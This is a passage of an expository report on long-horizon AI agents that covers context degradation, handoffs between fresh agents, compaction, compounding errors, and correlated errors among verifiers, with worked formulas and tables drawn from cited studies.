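A model can fail to use the information it needs even when all of it is in the context window. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested models on repetitive jobs that required handling every item in a text, such as sorting identifiers. The errors came from models losing their place rather than misunderstanding the task. Performance averaged across models was 62.8% lower with 128,000 tokens than with 4,000. The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 55%.

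Agents often work with contexts in this range. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software tasks. If this total includes everything the model read at each turn, its context held about 52,000 tokens on average. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites research in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks, but under 10% of the same tasks when given a longer history.

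Long contexts harm some kinds of work more than others. Anchan and Sen gave arithmetic problems to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of them. The model got the arithmetic wrong about 6% of the time with or without the prose. But the instructions at the top also asked for a final line in a particular format. The model always included this line when there was no prose, but with 63,000 tokens of it, the model left the line out of a quarter of its responses, usually after finding the right number.

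*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the drop in success on longer tasks mainly to the number of dependent steps, not to context length. In its experiment, success fell as tasks grew from 2 to 32 steps. Padding the context with extra text did not make the decline significantly steeper, but compressing the context did. Thirty-two steps is not many for an agent, and padding may be easier to ignore than the agent's own history, which mixes mistakes and abandoned plans with details it still needs. Still, the result suggests that shortening the context doesn't automatically help.

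A new agent starts with a nearly empty context window, which holds its instructions but none of its predecessor's failed attempts. It also lacks any details its predecessor didn't write down.

### Why one agent should do better in theory

There is a simple mathematical argument against handing over at all. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the first agent's context, and *M* the message that the agent writes for its successor. Then

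*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarizes. It follows that the first agent can always do at least as well as its successor. If the successor has a good way of finding the answer from the summary, the first agent could write the same summary and then use the same method.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a more general version. An ideal decision-maker who sees all the same information does at least as well as any network of agents in which messages don't travel in circles, even if the agents bring in new information, such as the output of a tool. The paper also shows that, on a logarithmic scale, the loss along a chain of handoffs is the sum of the losses at each one. None of these losses can be negative,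 so a later agent can't recover what an earlier message left out unless it finds the information elsewhere.

In one test, GPT-4.1 mini answered 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A single agent got 90.7% right. Chains of two, three and five agents, which received no new information, got 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, the last no better than guessing. But a chain of three reached 75.2% when the agents passed on probabilities for the answers, so much of the loss came from the form of the messages.

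Both theorems compare the team with an agent that makes perfect use of its context, however long it is. This agent resembles the all-knowing decision-maker of classical economics, and Simon's objection to that decision-maker applies here too. The theorems show that a handoff can't help if a long context does no harm. They don't cover the case where an agent with a full context overlooks things that a fresh agent would notice.

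Tran and Kiela acknowledged this and tested it. They first compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same reasoning budget, on questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 37.9% for teams that worked in sequence and passed messages forward. Raising the budget to 10,000 tokens hardly changed either figure. However, the questions were short, so no agent had to handle a long history.

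The researchers then replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent was still ahead when 30% were replaced, but at 70% the sequence of agents did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. The experiment confirms that a team can outperform a single agent that can't use its context well. But context windows don't fill up with random words in practice, so developers can't use this result to decide when to replace an agent.

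### Adding up the two taxes

Anchan and Sen built a model to answer that question. A task has *L* steps, and all of them have to succeed. The chance of failing a step, *ε*(*c*), depends on *c*, the number of tokens in the agent's context at the time. To avoid multiplying long strings of probabilities, they convert each one into a loss:

*g*(*c*) = −ln(1 − *ε*(*c*))

Adding the losses over a whole task is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of success. If the losses total *G*, the chance of finishing the task is *e*⁻ᴳ. For small risks, the loss is about equal to the chance of failure, so a 1% risk is a loss of about 0.01. A total loss of 0.7 means a success rate of about 50%.

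Let the task statement have *c*₀ tokens, and let each step add *k* more. A single agent keeps everything, so its total loss is

*g*(*c*₀ + *k*) + *g*(*c*₀ + 2*k*) + … + *g*(*c*₀ + *Lk*)

In a relay, each agent takes *m* steps and then writes a summary of *s* tokens. The first agent's loss is the same sum, but with only *m* terms. Every later agent starts from the task statement and the summary, and the handoff costs *h*. Each of them therefore adds

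*h* + *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*) + … + *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *mk*)

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, a summary has 300, and the handoff tax is 0.02. The loss per step is

*g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible rather than measuring them. At the first transaction, the context holds 1,400 tokens and the agent fails just under 1% of the time. Each further transaction adds 0.002 to the loss per step. By the hundredth, a single agent has 41,000 tokens in its context and fails 19% of the time. Its losses over the 100 steps add up to 10.8, so it finishes about 2 ledgers in 100,000 without an error.

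If each agent takes ten steps, none of them ever has more than 5,300 tokens in its context. The first agent's loss is 0.18. Each of the other nine adds 0.195 for its steps and 0.02 for the handoff. The total is about 2.1, and the relay finishes 12% of the time. The formulas give these results for other lengths of turn:

| Steps per agent | Handoffs | Loss from the steps | Loss from the handoffs | Chance of finishing |
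|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.80 | 0 | 0.002% |
| 20 | 4 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.94 | 0.18 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 16% |
| 1 | 99 | 1.05 | 1.98 | 5% |

Very short turns do worse because the attention tax is already almost gone, so shortening turns further mainly adds handoffs. With one step per agent, each handoff adds a loss of 0.02, while the step that follows adds only about 0.01.

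We can also calculate the best length of turn. Let *λ* be the extra loss for each token in the context, here 0.000005. Over a turn of *m* steps, the growing context costs about *λkm*/2 per step, and the handoff costs *h*/*m* per step. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

*m* = √(2*h* / *λk*)

or about 4.5 steps in the example. Because of the square root, a handoff tax four times as high would only double the best length of turn. If *λ* is zero, there is no attention tax and a single agent is always at least as good as a relay. This is how the model reproduces the conclusion of the two theorems.

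In the model, short-lived agents help only up to a point. A single agent's loss grows with the square of the number of steps, while a relay's grows in proportion to it. The relay does much better, but with five-step turns it would still finish a ledger of 1,000 transactions only about once in 100 million attempts. A very long project therefore also needs verifiers to catch the errors that fresh agents still make.

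The model also assumes that a 300-token summary is as good after 900 transactions as after five. That seems reasonable for a ledger, where a running balance replaces the transactions before it, but Ought's relay players sometimes inherited ten pages of notes. If summaries have to grow with the project, each new agent starts with more of its context window already filled, and the advantage of a fresh start shrinks.

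### A test on artificial ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested their model with gpt-oss-20b on computer-generated ledgers. Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and temporary holds. Some transactions canceled an earlier one or released a hold, but gave only its code, not its amount. The agent had to look up the amount, which had appeared 3 to 12 transactions earlier, in its own context or in a predecessor's note. In the relay, each agent handled five transactions.

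Anchan and Sen measured the attention tax from runs by single agents. The failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in the context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they stopped an agent after twelve transactions and ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh agent and a note. The fresh agents failed on 2.0% of transactions, compared with 5.2% for the agents that continued, but a fresh agent should do better with so much less in its context. After allowing for that, they still estimated a handoff tax of 0.036.

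From these measurements, they calculated that a relay should beat a single agent on ledgers of ten or more transactions. They compared the two on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths:

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Relay, predicted | Relay, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

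These figures leave out the percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. The relay also did better at all three lengths when only the final balance counted. Every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. The relay's results are the real test of the predictions, since the predictions for the single agents come from the same runs they are supposed to predict.

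Anchan and Sen confirmed which system wins on longer ledgers, but not the length at which it starts to win, because they never ran a ledger of about ten transactions. Their uncertainty about that length runs from 6 to 27 transactions. The 95% interval for the handoff tax, from −0.10 to 0.18, includes zero. They also chose their method of analysis only after finishing all the runs. The results cover one small model on one task, and a stronger model that handles long contexts better should be able to take longer turns.

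The notes were also unusually easy to write. No transaction referred back more than twelve places, and each agent had instructions to record the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions, so the note could contain everything the next agent might need. Such a note would leave out Newman's vague doubts about a plan, because nobody would know to ask for them. The test is good evidence that fresh agents help when the designer knows what has to be passed on, but it gives little idea of how much is lost when nobody knows.

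### When a different model takes over

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs between a cheap model and a stronger one on 500 programming tasks. It tested two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol from OpenAI. In some runs the stronger model took over partway through, and in others the cheap one did. The successor always inherited the edited files, either alone or with a summary or full history of the earlier work.

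The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each arrangement closed. A score of 0% means the pair did only as well as the cheap model alone, and 100% means it did as well as the stronger one.

| What the successor received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Files and the predecessor's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
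| Files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model taking over from a weak one did best when it saw the least of the weak model's reasoning, while a weak model benefited from seeing a strong one's. Models seem to follow their predecessor's wrong turns, or at least get distracted by them, whereas an ideal reader would ignore any useless history and so never be hurt by it.

For the two Claude models, finishing a task with the full history cost an average of $1.61. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. Ganz and colleagues call this penalty in money and quality the handoff tax, which is different from the loss in Anchan and Sen's model. They ran each arrangement only once per task, and the differences between a full history and a summary are small. The advantage of dropping the weak model's history altogether is clearer, especially for GPT-5.6.

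Identical agents are equally capable, but one that has gone wrong may still make its successor's work worse. If so, the best handoff depends on how well the work was going, which the outgoing agent may not know.

### Summarizing one's own context

The same loss can occur without a successor when an agent's scaffold replaces a long history with a summary, which developers call compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long tasks, with scaffolds now starting it well before the context window is full. Because the model's weights stay fixed, the agent keeps nothing from the deleted history except what the summary includes, so it is in the same position as a fresh copy given that summary.

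*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls a summary a prediction about what the rest of the session will need. *KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can be safe in every case. If a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can produce the same summary, and the agent can't tell which one occurred when a later step depends on the difference. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing a coin and has to remember every result. If its summary has a fixed maximum length, it will eventually forget some of the tosses. Repeated summarizing makes the loss worse, because each new summary is partly a summary of an older one.

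Summaries usually lose exact numbers and exceptions to general rules first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). A summary may record that a drug works against several enzymes but omit the figures for how well it works against each. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the agent doesn't notice such errors and continues from the faulty summary. Once the scaffold has deleted the history, nobody can correct them.

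Compaction can erase an agent's instructions while having surprisingly little effect on its scores in standard tests. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) had two models with million-token windows compact their contexts at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Their scores hardly changed, but of the three rules checked, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent can apparently finish a programming task from the files and the tests while forgetting what it was not supposed to do, which a benchmark that scores only the finished work would not detect.

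Instructions therefore seem to be at risk whether or not the context is compacted. The small model in Anchan and Sen's arithmetic test ignored an instruction that was still in its context, and compaction can delete instructions. A simple remedy is to leave the original instructions out of the summary and reinsert them word for word after each compaction. This protects rules given at the start, but not those the agent worked out along the way.

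### What agents' handoff records contain

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures how much work a good record saves. The researchers interrupted coding agents on 75 tasks at 181 points, for example just after the first test result, and had a successor continue from the same files. When both agents ran on the same Qwen model, successors with only the files took a median of 99 actions and tool responses to finish. With the full history the median was 41, and with notes it was 53 to 55. The notes added fewer than 3,000 characters to the first prompt, compared with about 80,000 for the full history.

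Notes made less difference to whether the successor solved the task. It succeeded 46% of the time with only the files and 51% with notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of what a predecessor knows about a small programming task is evidently still in the code, and a successor can work it out again with some extra effort. This took the most effort when the predecessor had just changed the code in response to a failed test, because the files don't show what failed or why the code changed.

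KC and Budathoki compared free-form summaries with notes that had fixed fields for the changed files, the latest test command, the evidence from tests, anything still uncertain, the risk of having to undo a change, and how to verify the result. Software filled in some of the fields from the logs, so those fields didn't depend on the outgoing agent's memory or honesty. The list is quite similar to I-PASS, but the notes with fixed fields did no better than the free-form summaries. Models may already include most of these points when a scaffold asks them to summarize work for a successor.

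On projects with many sessions, scaffolds keep such information in progress files, which the agent reads at the start of each session. According to MemexAI's *long horizon agents need memory*, a blog post from a vendor of memory software, Anthropic found that its long-running agents do better if they first read the list of planned features, along with what was done recently and what earlier sessions have verified. A new agent can learn from the feature list what remains to be done without reading how the rest got done.

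Some records are meant more for the software that runs an agent than for the model itself. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager's approval, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the program crashes, the restarted agent mustn't order the parts again. The software therefore records the result of every step that affects the outside world, and after a crash it skips completed steps. Such a log preserves what happened more reliably than a summary does, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose one supplier over another.

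Scaffolds can also save the full history to a file so the agent can look up details later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no consistent benefit from this, although in principle it should recover most of what is lost in a handoff. One possible reason is that an agent won't search the file unless something in its context indicates that a detail is missing. Pi, a scaffold for coding agents, begins every compacted context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

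A successor also has to decide how much to trust what it inherits, which may include a mistake, as happened in Ought's longest relay. KC and Budathoki told their agents to treat the notes as evidence about the past and to inspect the files before relying on the notes.

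## Whether errors compound or are caught

Suppose that each handoff in a project succeeds 98% of the time, and that a single failed handoff ruins the project. The chance that *n* handoffs all succeed is then

0.98ⁿ

If each handoff independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is 67% for twenty handoffs, but 0.7% for the 249 handoffs in the serial part of a 100-person-year project. If checks repair nine errors in ten, the failure rate per handoff falls to 0.2%, and these chances rise to 96% and 61%.

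This product rule assumes that every handoff has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. Suppose instead that half of all projects are so straightforward that no handoff fails, while 4% of handoffs fail in the other half. The average failure rate is still 2%, but about half of all projects would get through 249 handoffs without a failure.

The rule also assumes that nobody fixes an error once it has slipped through. Suppose that each handoff has a 2% chance of introducing an error, and that every later agent has a 10% chance of finding and fixing each remaining error. Errors then build up only to an average of 0.2, where agents fix them as fast as they make them. However long the project runs, it has about an 82% chance of being free of errors at any given point. The 10% is invented, and the real chance was close to zero in Ought's longest relay and is probably much higher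 for agents with tests to run, such as Greenblatt's. The calculation also leaves out that an error gets harder to fix once other work depends on it.

### Loss of control in a hierarchy

The economist Oliver Williamson applied similar arithmetic to firms in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett to show how messages change as people pass them on. Eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

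In Williamson's model, only a fraction *α* of what subordinates do serves their manager's aims. The losses multiply from level to level, so in a firm with *n* levels, the share of the lowest level's work that serves the aims of the top is

*α*ⁿ⁻¹

If *α* is 90% and every manager has ten subordinates, a firm with six levels has 100,000 workers at the bottom, and 59% of their effort serves the leaders' aims. A seventh level raises the number of bottom-level workers to a million but lowers the share to 53%. Each new level makes useful work more expensive, so at some size the firm should stop growing.

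Errors can compound across far fewer links in a hierarchy than in a relay. Five links separate the top of the six-level firm from any of its 100,000 workers, whereas a relay of 100,000 agents has 99,999. This advantage disappears for the serial part of a project, where the agents have to work one after another no matter who manages them.

Williamson's losses are also milder than those in the product rule, because a firm that wastes 41% of its effort still produces something, while a proof with one false step may be worthless. *α* isn't fixed, either. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that whether loss of control limits a firm's size at all depends on how managers supervise their staff.

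### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Checking has its own drawbacks, because a reviewer can reject good work as well as approve bad work. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by comparing organizations in which a project needs every reviewer's approval with organizations in which one approval is enough.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 pieces of work, 800 good and 200 bad. Each reviewer approves 90% of the good pieces and 20% of the bad ones, independently of other reviewers.

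| Rule | Good pieces refused | Bad pieces approved | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 152 | 8 | 1,760 |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 8 | 72 | 1,240 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, letting either reviewer approve a piece is best, with 80 mistakes instead of 120 or 160. Requiring both approvals becomes best once a wrong approval is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With these numbers, and ignoring the resources spent on reviewing, a single reviewer is never the best choice.

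On a long project, wrongly approving a piece of work usually does more harm than wrongly refusing one. Other agents may build on the bad piece for weeks, while a refused piece can often be redone in hours. That favors strict review, but only up to a point. If ten reviewers each independently approved 90% of good pieces, and all ten had to approve, only 35% of good pieces would pass on the first attempt. An agent might also respond to a wrong refusal by changing something that already worked.

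### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The product rule makes a prediction about single agents too. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% horizon of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The tasks it can complete 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it can complete 50% of the time. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

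If he was right, replacing agents wouldn't help by itself, because two eight-hour tasks would be just as risky as one sixteen-hour task. Dividing the work would help only if someone checked the first half before the second half began.

A constant failure rate fitted METR's data on agents fairly well, but not its data on people. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so at a constant failure rate they should have completed 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought this might be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, or because the data mix people of different abilities.

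In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the failure rate to change during a task. It replaces the formula above with

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* is 1 if the rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For workers with the same 50% horizon, the formula gives these success rates:

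| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

If an agent's failure rate falls as it works, splitting a long task among short-lived agents would make success less likely. *On economics of ASI agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that each fresh agent would start again at the high initial rate. On a task eight times as long as the horizon, one agent would succeed 9% of the time, while eight fresh agents in a row, each doing an eighth of the work, would succeed 0.4% of the time.

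*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from success curves like METR's whether agents become more reliable as a task goes on. METR doesn't run the first half of a long task separately, so its curves compare different tasks. Suppose that agents fail at a constant rate during any one task, but that some tasks are riskier per minute than others. The average curve then falls quickly at first, because agents fail the riskier tasks, and more slowly later, because they still succeed at the safer ones. An agent that became more reliable during each task would produce the same curve. Tasks do seem to differ this much, since among tasks of about the same length, GPT-5 always succeeded on some and always failed on others.

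Repeated attempts at a task provide more information, because large differences between tasks make those attempts succeed or fail together. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls over the course of a task, and some evidence that it rises for several of the strongest models. But this analysis has to assume that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be as a short task.

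Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got the first 24 results right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. gpt-oss-20b also did worse on the shared steps when the chain was longer. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain most of the effect on Qwen, although they added only 144 tokens.

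When Zhao instead gave Qwen the correct 24th result and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate fell to about that of a short chain. The experiment used small models on a task without tools, so it may not apply to coding agents. But it suggests that fresh agents can help even when contexts are short, provided someone makes sure the intermediate result is correct.

The dispute also matters for planning because a long chain of agents needs pieces short enough for agents to complete very reliably, and nobody knows how short that is. According to Ord, METR's own type of curve fits the data about as well as the new formula but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long.

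### Errors that lead to more errors

Some errors raise the chance of further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Nearly all the models first tested got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, rather than staying constant as in the product rule.

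To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but were still less accurate when the history was full of errors. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns helped.

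The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem than it was in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also noticed that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while older ones often repeated an action that had failed. However, the Qwen3 finding concerns simple sums, and Ganz and colleagues' experiments suggest that even strong models do worse after reading a weaker model's failed attempt. A new agent doesn't see its predecessor's conversation, but it still inherits any mistakes in the files it is given.

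Sinha and colleagues also draw an optimistic conclusion from the product rule. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

ln 0.5 / ln *p*

Suppose each step of a task independently has a probability *p* of ending without an uncorrected error, and a single uncorrected error makes the task fail. An agent then has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps when *p* is 99%, and one of 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the possible task ten times as long. Better checking has the same effect as a better model, since both lower the chance that a step ends in an uncorrected error.

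### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) pushed this idea to an extreme using the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

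Their system, MAKER, uses a new agent for every move. Each agent receives the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and replies with the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answer the same question, and the system keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

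1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which made an error on roughly one move in 1,000. With a single vote per move, it would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. At that error rate, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. They chose three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

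The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times as long would need one or two more votes per move. This is the strongest demonstration that errors don't have to compound. But the puzzle was unusually easy to split, for reasons that have little to do with voting.

The solution follows a known rule that a short ordinary program could carry out. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who knows the rule, the position and the previous move can find the next move without planning the other million moves. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy into every prompt because they wanted to test whether agents could carry out a plan rather than find one.

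A handoff also loses no information, because the positions of the 20 disks completely describe the state of the work. Anchan and Sen show that a million-step task has a reasonable chance of success only if the handoff tax is around one in a million or less, however good the voting is. At one in 100,000, the chance of solving the puzzle would be at most 0.003%. A summary of a software project is unlikely to meet the one-in-a-million requirement.

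Voting works best when each question has one short correct answer. MAKER counts votes by looking for exact matches, and the computation it needs rises exponentially with the number of steps per agent, because long answers rarely match. Two agents that each spend a day on a shop's checkout pages would almost never write identical code. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting made only a marginal difference when a model had to carry out many steps before answering. For larger pieces of work, a team needs a verifier that can recognize a good result even if no other agent has produced the same one.

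Meyerson and colleagues have started to extend the method to tasks with no known way to split them up. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split the problem and others voted on the proposals. The results were promising, but multiplication also has well-known methods and exact answers.

### How early agent teams failed

Most agent teams of the time did nothing as careful. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven frameworks for building such teams on more than 200 tasks, including programming and mathematics. Six experts read records of the runs and sorted the failures into 14 types, which make up a taxonomy called MAST. In the April 2025 version, Cemri and colleagues grouped them as follows:

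| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation's history |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 21% | Checking incompletely, wrongly or not at all |

The shares don't measure how useful better checks would have been. If an agent ignores a requirement, that counts as a first-category failure even if a reviewer would have caught it. So the 21% probably understates how much checking matters.

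These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the models studied included GPT-4 and Claude 3. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not be enough, since even organizations of capable people can fail if badly structured. The comparison is reasonable, but a study of old models can't show which failures persist in new ones.

A later taxonomy, in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), describes failures of checking in more detail. It covers teams whose agents each keep their own private context. The failures include treating agreement between agents as confirmation when nobody has checked it, and "detection without consequence", where a reviewer finds a problem but nobody has to act on it.

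In forecasting experiments in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), how agents communicated seemed to affect how they failed. In one case, agents working in sequence turned thin evidence into a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. In another, agents criticized each other's forecasts, and the group talked a correct minority out of its view. These cases illustrate how errors can go unchecked when agents interact too little and spread to the whole group when they interact too much. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends checking the evidence, preserving disagreement, and using human reviewers when the stakes are high.

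### Checkers that miss the same errors

Three independent checkers who each miss 10% of errors all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. But suppose that in 30% of cases they fail or succeed as one, perhaps because they run on the same model. In those cases three checkers are no better than one. The chance that all three miss an error is then

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³ ≈ 3.1%

or about thirty times as high as before. Adding more checkers of the same kind can never bring it below 3%.

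Anchan and Sen include such correlated errors in their model of agent teams. They consider a ledger transaction that each agent gets wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between agents' errors. If the agents either fail together or fail independently, as in the example above, a majority vote among any number of them still gets the transaction wrong at least 0.7% of the time. With the same correlation but a different pattern of shared errors, this floor could be as high as 3.1%. If one agent can get its error rate below this floor by reasoning for longer, that is a better use of tokens than a very large vote.

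Even in MAKER, agents shared some errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers, which tended to come from confused agents. Discarding those answers removed many of these double errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

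Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

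Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A well-written wrong answer tempts everyone, and large question sets contain some mistakes in the answer key, where good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. The 60% also applies only when both models are wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second model misses an error made by the first. Still, it is a reason to be wary of teams that treat agreement as confirmation.

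*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. High correlations like these can also arise when forecasters know equally little. Two people who give every event a 50% chance make identical errors, even if they have never met. Without a comparison with human forecasters, the result doesn't show how much of the correlation is due to the models.

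The most relevant evidence for teams comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who used one model's answers to grade other models. Each judge gave weaker models better marks than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was particularly strong for models from the judge's own company, and an agent that reviews a copy of itself is an extreme case of the same problem.

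Anchan and Sen also give a formula for a verifier that orders one retry whenever it finds an error. Let *e* be the chance that the original work is wrong, *q* the chance that the verifier notices, and *r* the chance that the retry fails too. The work is still wrong afterward with probability

*e*(1 − *q*) + *eqr*

The first term covers the errors that the verifier misses, and the second covers those that it finds but the retry doesn't fix. Shared blind spots lower *q*. For example, a verifier might normally catch 95% of errors but miss all those whose cause it shares with the original agent. If those make up 30% of errors, it catches only 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 67% of the total. If four in five retries succeed, the team repairs 53% of errors instead of the 90% assumed at the start. With each handoff 98% reliable before repair, the chance that 20 handoffs all succeed then falls from 96% to 83%, and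 the chance that 249 all succeed falls from 61% to 10%.

Anchan and Sen suspect that a fresh agent is less likely to repeat the mistakes in a piece of work than the agent that wrote it, because the fresh agent hasn't read the reasoning that led to them. They didn't test this. A stronger remedy is a check that adds information. Running a program shows what it does, and a proof checker applies fixed rules, so neither depends on a model's opinion of the work. But tests can contain an agent's misunderstanding if the same agent wrote them, and a proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem states what its authors meant.

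## What teams of AI agents have completed, and where they have failed

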